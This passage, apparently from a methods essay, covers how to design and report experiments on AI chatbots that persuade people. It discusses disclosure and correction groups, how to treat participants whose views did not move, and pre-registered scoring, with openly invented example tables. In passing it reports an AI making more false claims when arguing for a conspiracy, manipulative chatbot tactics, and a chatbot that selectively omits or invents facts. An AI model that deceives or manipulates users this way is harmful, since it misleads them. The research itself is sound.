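Keeping the method fixed is hard. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues reversed the AI's side and left the rest of its instructions the same, but the AI made more false claims when it argued *for* a conspiracy theory, so its method changed too. Checking the transcripts afterwards may not help much. When two researchers on Smith and colleagues' team labelled the manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs at all.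 It would be safer to write the important passages in advance, with matching versions for each side.

### Separating the disclosure from the correction

Participants in the conspiracy studies received the disclosure and the correction together. To separate the effects, researchers could divide people into four groups after the conversation, giving them the disclosure, the correction, both or neither. Suppose average support for the charge rises from 45 to 60 during the chat, and the groups later give these invented ratings:

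| | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 57 | 48 |
| Disclosure | 53 | 42 |

Support fell by three points in the group that received neither the disclosure nor the correction, so that much of the fall in the other groups would have happened anyway. Compared with that group, disclosure alone lowered support by four points, correction alone by nine, and the two together by 15. The separate effects add up to only 13 points, so each may have made the other slightly more effective. A study that included only the group given both would show an 18-point fall, but not how much of it came from learning about the method.

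Existing studies don't include this comparison group. Salvi and colleagues debriefed everyone before the second choice. Costello and colleagues left out a group that didn't discuss the conspiracy theory, because earlier work had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated. That finding shows that beliefs stay fairly steady when nobody tries to change them, but not how quickly a newly changed belief fades.

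The correction and the disclosure have to stay separate. The correction could be a fact sheet from the council that includes the shopkeepers' losses and doesn't mention the chatbot. The disclosure should describe how the chatbot chose its facts without naming the ones it left out. This works when the chatbot selected facts but not very well when it invented them, because anyone who learns that a figure is false can guess that the chatbot made it up.

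Only people who have seen the disclosure can judge the method, so the other two groups should answer the questions about it after a full debriefing at the end. If the chatbot has said anything false, the wait should last minutes rather than days, perhaps filled with an unrelated task. A study that uses only true statements about car parks could reasonably wait a week, which would allow time for ordinary fading to appear.

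### People whose views never moved

Many people don't move towards an AI's position. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants gave their views before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their belief didn't change in 22.1% of cases, and in another 19.3% their stance moved away from the AI's.

It's tempting to leave these people out, since they have no change to endorse. But leaving them out can create a difference between two methods where none exists. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 100 people. In each group, 40 are easygoing and would approve of either chatbot, while 60 are wary and would approve of neither. These figures are invented:

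| | Easygoing people persuaded | Wary people persuaded | Approval among the persuaded | Approval among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle chatbot | 30 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 67% | 40% |
| Forceful chatbot | 30 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 40% | 40% |

Everyone either approves of both chatbots or objects to both. The forceful one looks much less acceptable when researchers count only the people it persuaded, because it persuaded more of those who object to both.

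To compare methods, researchers should use the answers of everyone they randomly assigned, including people whose views didn't change. The four-way table of endorsements has a different purpose and should include only people who moved towards the AI's position. Alongside the table, the report should give the number of people who didn't move and the number who moved away, with their ratings of the method.

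Researchers also have to decide in advance how large a change in a rating must be to count. A two-point change on a scale from 0 to 100 could be a slip of the hand. Ratings from people who talked to an AI about something unrelated would show how much answers vary anyway.

### What to report

A good report would start with how many people talked to the AI and how many moved towards its position, then show all four combinations of answers for those who moved. This example uses the hundred invented people, and their reasons are also invented. The intervals allow for chance in who took part but not for errors in the answers.

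| | People | 95% interval | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the belief, approves the method | 45 | 36–55% | 24 checked the facts; 16 still find the AI's argument convincing; 5 gave no particular reason |
| Keeps the belief, rejects the method | 25 | 18–34% | 15 object only to how the AI treated them; 7 distrust its argument but checked the facts; 3 distrust its argument but still rely on it |
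| Drops the belief, approves the method | 10 | 6–17% | 7 heard the other side; 3 had treated the chat as practice |
| Drops the belief, rejects the method | 20 | 13–29% | 13 distrust the argument; 7 were embarrassed or annoyed |

The reasons people give can change how a row should be interpreted. Of the 25 people who answered like Carol, three say they distrust the argument but still rely on it, so their belief should be re-examined. Another 15 object only to how they were treated, which gives no reason to doubt what they believe.

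Averages can hide such differences. After the debriefing in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people reported similar changes of opinion whether or not they had seen the warnings during the chat. But in their written comments, those who had seen the warnings more often said the debriefing had confirmed a suspicion, while the others more often said they had learned something new.

With only a hundred people, the intervals for the smaller groups are wide. The share who approve of the method but drop the belief could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. A report should also include the retest results and an estimate of how many split cases error alone would produce. If the results change when researchers move the cut-offs or reverse the order of the questions, the report should include those alternative results too.

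Researchers should choose the scoring rule before they see any answers, so that they can't pick the one that gives the endorsement rate they hoped for. They should register it publicly, along with the cut-offs, the treatment of "unsure" and how much of a change someone must keep. If they later decide that another rule makes more sense, they can report its result too, labelled as a later choice. Publishing each person's pair of answers, with identifying details removed, would let a council that cares about lasting support and a regulator that cares about conduct apply different rules to the same data.
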